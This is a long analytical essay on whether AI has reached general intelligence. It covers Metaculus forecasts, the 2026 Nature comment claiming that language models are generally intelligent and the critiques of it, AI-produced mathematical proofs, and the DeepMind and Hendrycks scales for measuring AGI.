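Part of the delay comes from the question staying open. If forecasters think the chance of resolution is the same every month, their median moves one month later for each month that passes without resolution. However, the median moved sixteen months later in roughly a year, between mid-2025 and about June 2026, so forecasters must also have grown more pessimistic. They may have started to doubt that anyone would run the test, or looked more closely at the conditions, but we can't tell which from the medians alone.

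By autumn 2026 the median had moved earlier again, by more than nine months. Forecasts for the harder question moved more simply, from June 2033 to November 2030 in about a year, perhaps because they depended more on what people expected AI could do and less on whether anyone would test it.

The easier question originally asked about the first "artificial general intelligence", and its web address still contains that title. People once quoted its forecast as a date for AGI, but Metaculus later changed the term to "weakly general AI". The Decoder called the same thing "human-like AI" in a headline. Neither question forecasts when AI will be able to do most jobs, since a system could meet all four of the easier question's conditions and still be unable to do useful office work.

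The blogger Scott Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets and Metaculus are always trying to trick people with their resolution criteria. That seems unfair to these two questions, because anyone can read their conditions. But forecasters who want to predict what AI can do, rather than whether someone will organise a Turing test, would do better to choose conditions that someone is already measuring, or to name in advance who will run the test and who will pay for it. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet at least provides for a final session in 2029.

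## The argument in Nature that human-level AI is already here

The Metaculus forecasters may be waiting for a test that nobody will hold. In February 2026 four academics argued in the journal Nature that there was no need to wait, because language models already had general intelligence. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, drew letters to Nature and long arguments on philosophy blogs. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin studies machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. (He is not the Ben Bergen of the San Diego Turing tests.)

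The *Nature* comment starts from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Duraisamy, in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, a sympathetic response to the comment, points out that this doesn't specify which human. A physicist may be unable to write a decent sonnet, and a poet may be unable to solve an equation. If general intelligence requires matching a composite of every human expert, then no human has it.

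Chen and colleagues therefore ask only for enough breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. Clear cases show roughly how much is enough. In passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they say that people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it, and that any exact threshold in between would be arbitrary. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

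1. A system has general intelligence if its mental abilities are broad and deep enough, judged against clear cases such as people.
2. It does not have to be perfect, master every subject, work like a human mind or surpass one.
3. People credit each other with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside anyone's head, and the same evidence should count for machines.
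4. Current language models supply this evidence, and more of it than people ask of each other.

Therefore, current language models have general intelligence.

The first two premises define the term, and the third specifies what counts as evidence. Only the fourth depends on what models can do. To support it, the authors sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

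The Nature paper argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers. It did not treat the third as necessary for general intelligence, since hardly any people have made a revolutionary breakthrough and nobody concludes that the rest lack it.

### Language as an "AGI-complete" task

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in 2023, when the models were much worse. They wrote that systems like ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that these models invented court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple sums wrong, but argued that fixing every flaw, including the ones people share, would require superintelligence.

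Their evidence was that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this was because language is an "AGI-complete" task. The term comes from computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class if a method for solving it can be turned into a method for solving every other problem in the class. A system that has mastered language can attempt any task a person can put into words, and it can use other software for tasks it does badly.

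Computer scientists have proved that the conversion works for the problems they call complete, however, and nobody has proved anything similar about language. The argument rests on an assumption that whatever makes a system good enough at predicting text will also make it good at other tasks, though models since 2023 have made that more plausible. The other difficulty is that a system can be able to attempt any task without being able to do it. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, rejected the essay within about a week. Chen and colleagues partly avoid these problems by requiring depth as well as breadth, which is why their argument would have been hard to make in 2023.

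### Parrots, bodies and oracles

Much of the Nature comment deals with objections, and the replies vary in quality.

People who call language models "stochastic parrots" believe the models only recombine patterns from their training text, without understanding, and must therefore fail at anything new. According to Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026), Chen and colleagues answer that models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems. This is their best reply because it shows that the critics' prediction was wrong.

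In the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), some commenters, including one who works on computer vision, put the objection in statistical terms. They said that models can interpolate between examples in their training data but can't extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter pointed out that this distinction is hard to apply to data with very many dimensions, where nearly every new input counts as extrapolation. For example, if a new input has a 99% chance of falling within the range of the training data on each of 1,000 independent features, the chance that it does so on all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

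The reply on world models is weaker. Critics say that language models have no internal picture of the physical world, and the authors respond that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances differed. By that standard, a language model that can explain what would happen to a rubber bridge has a world model. But Block's lookup machine could answer that question too, without any internal picture of the world. Researchers can instead look for world models inside a network, and a commenter at Leiter Reports cites studies that found evidence for and against them.

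On embodiment, the authors argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. The alien is a good example, but Hawking is a bad one because he learned about the world through a body like everyone else. The philosopher Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, says the real worry is whether a system can respond and adapt to feedback from its surroundings. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), a paper by Emmanuel Pothos and Dominic Widdows, also lists embodiment among the ingredients of humanity's greatest intellectual achievements, along with invention, complex inference and self-awareness.

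Daniel Story also noticed an inconsistency here. The Nature article calls it anthropocentric to require motor skills, but it starts from a definition based on what humans can do. It could resolve this by saying that moving about isn't a cognitive task, but that would be a choice about how to define "cognitive", and robotics engineers might reasonably object to it.

A related complaint is that models are limited to what people have written down. Brian Leiter, who runs the blog and teaches law, observes that models decide cases like law students rather than like judges. Judges are sometimes moved by politics or social policy but leave this out of their opinions, so a model can't learn this from the opinions. A reader asked whether this shows a lack of intelligence or just ignorance. It looks more like ignorance, because a clever person who had read only published opinions would make the same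 mistake.

The Nature article concedes that models don't form independent goals, but compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered accurately but only when asked. Conner objects that this asserts that intelligence doesn't need autonomy without arguing for it. A commenter at Leiter Reports adds that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence has to work out what is worth doing. This is a serious objection about choosing goals, but it applies less to choosing methods, since reasoning models already set themselves subgoals, notice dead ends and return to earlier ideas. Whether a system counts as general if it chooses its own methods but never its own goals is mostly a matter of definition.

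The *Nature* article responds to the objection that models hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, by pointing out that people also have false memories and biases. This shows that making errors doesn't rule out intelligence. But Elisa Freschi objects that models make different kinds of mistakes from people, and another reader notes that a philosophy professor can usually say where their knowledge ends. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, offers some evidence for this difference. It describes an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models still gave confident ratings. The comparison with human error doesn't address this difference, which matters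 because a person who is wrong about as often as a model but knows when to hesitate is much more useful.

Finally, critics say that children learn from far fewer examples than models do. The reply in Nature is that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took one year. That is true, but the reply assumes that intelligence is what a system can do, not how readily it learns, and Gubrud's and Voss's ideas of AGI differ on this point.

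### Knowing how the machine works

Some critics think a language model's behaviour cannot settle whether it has human-level intelligence, because we already know how it produces that behaviour. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) says the argument treats humans and models as two black boxes when only the human mind is one. Engineers built the models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains everything the models do without any need to assume intelligence.

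The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) goes further in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, where he compares AI to stage magic. Nobody weighs the evidence on whether Penn and Teller have supernatural powers, he argues, because everyone knows they use sleight of hand. He also complains that the Nature paper's definition is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry, much as defining gold as "a yellowish metal" fails to separate it from pyrite.

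But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how the trained model works. A conjuror can explain every step of a trick, whereas Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Even a complete account of the mechanism might not rule out intelligence. If neuroscientists one day explain every human sentence in terms of electrical signals between cells, few people will conclude that humans aren't intelligent.

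Feser's pyrite example is harder to dismiss, because we do want to know what distinguishes the real thing. He says intelligence means forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one to another. Readers of his blog asked him to name a task that computers will therefore never be able to do. If there is no such task, he may be right about the nature of minds, but we can't use his objection to predict what AI will be able to do.

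### Why the same test can mean less for a machine

The third premise, that behaviour should count equally for people and machines, has a more practical weakness, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin explains at Daily Nous with an analogy. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If you learn that people nearby have been making very good imitation apples, a glance is no longer enough, and it isn't biased to look more closely. Maudlin thinks that knowing how a computer came about should likewise affect how we judge its output.

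He also relies on Block's lookup machine, and answers the objection about its size by saying that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. This assumes what he is trying to show, that language models are unintelligent. His point about the apples still holds without this argument.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues for looking more closely because exams for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Researchers at Apple also found that irrelevant details could make models fail at easy sums. In one problem, somebody picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five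 of them were a bit smaller than average", which doesn't change the total of 190.

These failures come from older models, and newer ones may well get the kiwi question right. Mitchell's more general point is that a person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, while a model often isn't. Psychologists noticed this pattern in people long ago, and the *g* factor is based on it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using the psychologists' definition. The pattern also lets us judge people on little evidence, since someone who passes a hard physics exam can almost certainly follow a recipe. Without a similar pattern in models, we have to test each ability separately, and even "more evidence than we ask of people" may not be enough.

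This seems to be the best reply to the Nature comment. It doesn't require a theory of consciousness or a special status for brains, and more testing could answer it, though tests still find problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models pass false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken, but that small changes can make the models fail. What models say in text is also sometimes inconsistent with what they do as agents.

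A cruder version of the complaint is that the authors set the bar too low. One commenter at Leiter Reports says that a person with a model's memory, data and computing power ought to do at least as well, and compares the achievement to firing a projectile from a cannon and declaring that we have mastered flight. But people don't have those resources, so this standard would be well above human level. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) makes a better objection, that any claim to be "human-level" depends on which people took the test and which questions they got. It proposes rating each ability by how rare it is, from level 0, where nearly everyone succeeds, to level 5, where about one person in B⁵ does. If B were 10, that would be one person in 100,000. A system would then have a profile of levels instead of a single yes or no on whether it is "human-level".

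### Did the authors change the meaning of AGI?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short version of their reply in Nature, object that the comment redefines AGI. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that recent writers have weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks or economically useful work. They cite a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

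Gubrud's original test of whether machines could take over people's work is close to the economic definition that Quattrociocchi and colleagues call new. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't clearly require autonomy, because in their mathematical set-up the environment supplies the rewards that the agent pursues. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a benchmark score is poor evidence of how a system copes with something unfamiliar.

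Others suspect that the term "AGI" is no longer informative. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, notes that the Nature article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use to mean superintelligence. Readers told that AGI has arrived may picture a robot from *Star Wars*, when the claim is about something like a competent conversationalist who is also good at physics. The post concludes that human intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so AI has reached the human level in one sense and not in another. Eryk Salvaggio raises a similar worry in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), which says that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and that calling this knowledge invites people to trust the model too much.

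Salvaggio adds that engineers designed these systems to produce the signs of thought that we use to judge them, so the judging is circular. This is a good objection to relying on fluent conversation. He makes an exception for computer code, because code either runs or doesn't, however the machine wrote it. Mathematical proofs belong in the same category.

### The superhuman tier, ten months later

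By February, AI models had solved some of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that the proofs recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people cared about them. A commenter at Leiter Reports saw no reason to expect original proofs from language models. Models then solved much harder problems within the year.

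In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which held that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had checked the proof. By July, someone using Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

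OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. The conjecture dates from 1991 and is about how sharply waves can focus. Proving it also settles two other central questions in analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI's account, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), came with a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line.

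On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost the same, but determinants of large matrices can be computed quickly, while the proofs show that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute every permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also appeared in November. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

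If the superhuman tier requires breakthroughs of this kind, AI has now reached it in mathematics. The problems were well known, and their answers were not in the training data. The proofs may recombine known techniques, but so do most human proofs, and experts who knew those techniques had failed for decades to find the right combination. There is now very little support for the parrot objection, at least as a prediction about what models can do.

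### Broad ability or one very deep one

The proofs come from geometry, algebra, analysis, complexity theory and number theory, a wider range than any one mathematician covers. But mathematics is only one of the five domains in the authors' own description of breadth. It also suits AI unusually well, because computers can check the answers and developers can train models on huge numbers of problems without relying on human judgment. We would expect models to succeed there even if they were much worse at practical reasoning, where answers can't be checked as easily. People also posed all of these problems in advance, and finding a good question can be as hard as answering it.

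People use the same Fable model to write code, draft letters and discuss their problems, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. That variety is the evidence that Fable is general. The proofs show how deep its ability goes in one area, mathematics, so they support the Nature argument on depth but add little on breadth.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and that it should not be placed on a single scale of intelligence. The Nature article's conclusion is still hard to reject under its own definition as of December 2026, because people's abilities are uneven too and the definition doesn't require uniform ability. It is much less clear that an employer or a government that hears "human-level" would expect such an uneven system. People would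 assume that a mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could also look after a shop for an afternoon, but they would have to test whether a model that had proved it could do the same.

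## Two scales for AGI: DeepMind's levels and a ten-part score

A yes-or-no answer about AGI doesn't suit a model that can prove a famous theorem but might not be able to look after a shop, so two groups of researchers have proposed scales instead. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems into levels by how well and how broadly they perform. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the structure of human intelligence tests to score models out of 100%.

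### DeepMind's grid

Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine existing ideas of AGI, including the Turing test, before writing their own. They decided a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Physical tasks would be optional, and a system would get credit for abilities that nobody had yet put to use. They also preferred a series of levels, like those engineers already used for self-driving cars, to a single threshold.

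DeepMind's grid classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is either "narrow", for a clearly defined set of tasks, or "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
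|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | none |

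The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English, so it can't reach the 50th percentile just by outperforming people who never learned the language. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks.

This is a much higher standard than it looks, because the comparison group changes with every task. A competent general system must match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounts and the median programmer at code, which no human could do. The *Nature* article argued that AGI shouldn't require matching a composite of human experts, yet "Competent AGI" requires something close to a composite of average professionals. Todd defends the comparison in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers don't hire randomly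 selected people for most jobs. That is a good reason to compare AI with skilled adults when asking what it could replace, but a poor one when asking whether it has the kind of general intelligence an ordinary person has.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots were competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that same year that AGI had already arrived, and their claim fits the emerging level of the grid. Morris and colleagues, however, thought the competent level was closest to what most other people meant by AGI. The two groups could therefore largely agree about what ChatGPT did while disagreeing about whether to call it AGI.

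Generality is the weaker half of the grid. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five levels of it for AI agents. Their objection matters because Morris and colleagues didn't say what proportion of tasks a system must master to count as general. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, since people are also inconsistent. They didn't choose the tasks either, and suggested that testers keep adding new ones. Two careful people could therefore use the grid and rate the same model differently.

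### What a "competent" rating would require now

Morris and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, but the revision mainly renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". The rating of chatbots was still dated 2023. Todd accurately cites the update as saying that AI had reached the emerging level and not the competent one, but that rating was not a new assessment of 2025 models.

Todd made his own assessment earlier in 2026, when GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the best models. He thought AI was superhuman at reading and recalling information, and expert at coding tasks that take people several hours. But he said it was worse than almost everyone at managing projects that last more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also thought it was bad at navigating by sight, at running a vending machine while somebody tried to scam it, and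 at judging its own confidence. In his view, these gaps kept AI below the competent level, however well it did elsewhere.

Some of Todd's list may already be out of date. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of the evidence on GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. But that score can't be converted into one of DeepMind's levels, because the proportion of tasks a model completes doesn't show where it would rank among skilled adults. Astra would be competent at those tasks if the median office worker completed 60% of them, but not if the median were 90%. The result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, is more suitable because it compares Astra with people. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of game levels, but those players were not a sample of adults skilled at anything in particular.

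Nobody has done the testing needed to justify a Competent rating. It would mean choosing a wide range of cognitive tasks, including long ones and ones that require learning, and measuring how skilled adults do on each. The system would then have to match the median skilled adult on nearly all of them.

DeepMind has moved in that direction with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Morris and Shane Legg. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Testers would give people and AI systems the same private tasks under the same conditions, then report the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. There is no overall score, and the paper's only profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say several faculties, including learning, have too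 few good tests.

They also chose a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. To show no weakness, a system would have to beat the median person in this sample on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, would manage that. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real proportion would be larger, but most educated adults would probably still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

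The closest thing to a newer rating is the personal opinion of Legg, who co-wrote the 2023 grid. In September 2026 he told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The same report gives DeepMind's current definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, a broader requirement than the "most" tasks in the 2023 grid.

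The meaning of "competent AGI" depends on whose scale is in use. The consultancy Forrester gave Astra that label in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. By Forrester's criteria, a competent system works within a specific domain under close supervision and needn't reliably fill the gaps in its own knowledge. On DeepMind's scale, a competent system has to match skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Forrester and Legg may therefore not disagree much about Astra's abilities.

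### Ten domains and a score out of 100%

Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, did choose the abilities to test. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which most modern intelligence tests draw on. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people a variety of tests and looking for groups of tests that the same people tended to do well on. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

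One standard list has 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of these, mostly to do with the senses and movement, and built their ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
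|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
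| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Most of GPT-5's gain came from mathematics, reasoning and sound. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 out of 10 for memory retrieval, where it earned none of the 4 points given for not making things up.

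These scores are estimates, because there is no fixed exam. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions, but different graders can reach different totals. There are no official scores for the models of 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 when it was last saved in August. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory if it had a good harness, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

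The zero for memory storage has attracted the most attention. A model can use anything in its current conversation, but the test measures whether it can learn something and still remember it days later. Developers work around the lack of long-term memory by putting huge amounts of text into the model's input or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

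Burnell and colleagues would count the workarounds. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because users never use the model alone. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, which is a bit like concluding that someone becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If a harness keeps good notes, the same model might score zero for memory with workarounds excluded and get a respectable score with them counted. The second score seems more relevant to someone deciding whether to use the system, provided the test lasts long enough for the notes to become disorganized.

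### One zero, two averages

The 57% is an arithmetic mean. With each domain rescaled to run from 0 to 100, GPT-5's score is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

Here a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on each other, so that a system with no lasting memory can't compensate by being excellent at algebra. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

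(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

A single zero wipes out everything else. The next table applies both methods to GPT-5 and to some imaginary systems.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 1 out of 100 for memory storage | 57 | 39 |
| GPT-5 with 30 out of 100 for memory storage | 60 | 54 |
| 100 in nine domains, 0 for memory storage | 90 | 0 |
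| 57 in all ten domains | 57 | 57 |

The system with nine perfect scores is far ahead of the one with 57 everywhere by the arithmetic mean, but far behind by the geometric mean. The choice of mean also affects which improvements developers have most reason to pursue. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30 adds only 3 points to the arithmetic mean but 54 to the geometric mean.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, rather than zero. (Fourati started from an arithmetic mean of 58%, which Hendrycks and colleagues later corrected to 57%.) The 16% comes from replacing the zero for memory with a tiny positive number, about a millionth of full marks. Using a billionth would have given 8%, and a hundredth would have given 39%. Nobody could tell a memory score of one millionth from one of one billionth, so the 16% reflects the choice of tiny number more than it reflects GPT-5's abilities.

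Fourati's preferred measure averages over a range of means, from the arithmetic to one harsher than the geometric, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. Fourati points out that this is closer to the model's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. This is weak support for the measure, because there is no reason 20% on a set of puzzles should represent the same amount of ability as 20% on a scale of general intelligence.

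Whether GPT-5 scores zero in any domain depends on how the domains are divided. The list of 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them too and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have had 20 out of 100 for long-term memory, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine domains would have been 54%, even though its memory would have been no better.

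It isn't obvious which average is right, even for people. In 1953 surgeons removed part of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests. If he were given a zero for memory, his geometric mean would also be zero, which would be absurd as a measure of his intelligence. But he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. The arithmetic mean is better for measuring how much ability a system has, and the geometric mean for judging whether it can be left to work alone.

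The choice of average doesn't affect whether AGI has arrived, though, because a system scores 100% by either method only if it gets full marks in all ten domains, and GPT-5 does not. The choice matters when people read the score as a distance, as in "more than halfway to AGI", or accept a lower pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

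### Weights, human tests and usefulness

Critics can similarly object to the weights, which count repeating rhythms and hearing speech as much as all of reasoning. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics were worth 20 points each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40, GPT-5 would score 74%. If those three shared only 10 points, it would score 46%. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that equal weights favour breadth and that other weightings could be reasonable. This is a fair defence of the pass mark, because no set of positive weights can turn an imperfect profile into 100%. But it doesn't justify using 57% to measure how much work is left, since that figure depends on the weights.

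A more serious worry is that psychologists designed the tests for people. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that such tests might not measure the same thing in a machine. A person's ability to repeat a long string of digits backwards predicts how they will cope with other tasks, but a program a few lines long can repeat the digits and do nothing else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that although CHC theory fixes the domains, the score's designers still had to decide how to adapt the tests, what kinds of memory to allow and how to combine the results.

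Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this by testing many narrow abilities directly instead of inferring some from high scores in others. They also advise graders to rephrase questions, in case a model has seen them in training. But more testing within the domains of CHC theory won't cover abilities the theory leaves out. Psychologists found its broad abilities by studying how people differ, so something nearly every adult does equally well may never appear on the list. Jagged systems are most likely to surprise us by failing at exactly those things. Todd similarly guesses that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

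The pass mark may also be too high. A deaf professor would lose marks for auditory processing, yet few people would deny that she has general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything in the tests, not just someone with a college degree. A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, points out that this makes the test the working definition, rather than the sentence about a well-educated adult. The two standards could easily differ, since nobody has shown what well-educated adults would score. Burnell and colleagues likewise complain that earlier efforts, in which they include this one, lack robust comparisons with people.

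The score doesn't require a system to be useful, either. A system could score 100% and still be too expensive or unreliable to employ. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately reject definitions based on profit, because the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Separating the two makes sense, but it means a government can't use the score to tell when many people will lose their jobs.

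### OpenAI's definition and the evidence it needs

Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do most economically valuable work better than people. Because this definition depends on work, a system could meet it with no memory for rhythms, and a system with a perfect score on all ten domains might still fail it.

Morris and colleagues liked that the charter's definition ignores how a system works, but thought it might leave out parts of intelligence with no clear economic value, such as artistic creativity. They also worried that it implies a system must be deployed to count as AGI. If AGI exists only once it has done most of the work, a law that keeps AI out of hospitals could delay AGI without changing what any system can do. They preferred to ask whether a system *could* do the work.

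People also disagree about how high the charter's standard is. Morris and colleagues equated it with their fourth level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Todd takes it to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, although the charter's word "most" could mean just over half. Legg said in September that Astra didn't seem to meet OpenAI's own definition, which 凤凰网 describes as about cognitive work. The charter isn't limited to cognitive work, but Morris and colleagues noted that OpenAI had closed its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests that it wasn't counting on robots to reach AGI.

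To test the claim, testers would first have to decide what counts as half of all economically valuable work. The answer would depend on whether they counted jobs, hours or wages, and whether they included physical labour. They could then draw a random sample of jobs and give each to the AI system and to experienced workers, with the same instructions, accounts and deadlines. This would resemble Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, repeated across the whole economy. Employers would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. Because the charter says "highly autonomous", the testers would have to record every time a person stepped in to help the AI system.

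Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute for this. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, both of which test work-like tasks. A score of 59.3% covers most of the tasks on one benchmark, not most of the work that people are paid for. Jobs are also made of many tasks that depend on each other. A system that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will complete all ten without a mistake only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), unless it can catch its own errors.

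Employment figures would be easier to collect than a trial like this, but they could overstate or understate what AI can do. A company might replace its support staff with a less capable AI because the AI costs a tenth as much. A hospital might keep its radiologists even after an AI outperformed them, because the law requires a doctor's signature.

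## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

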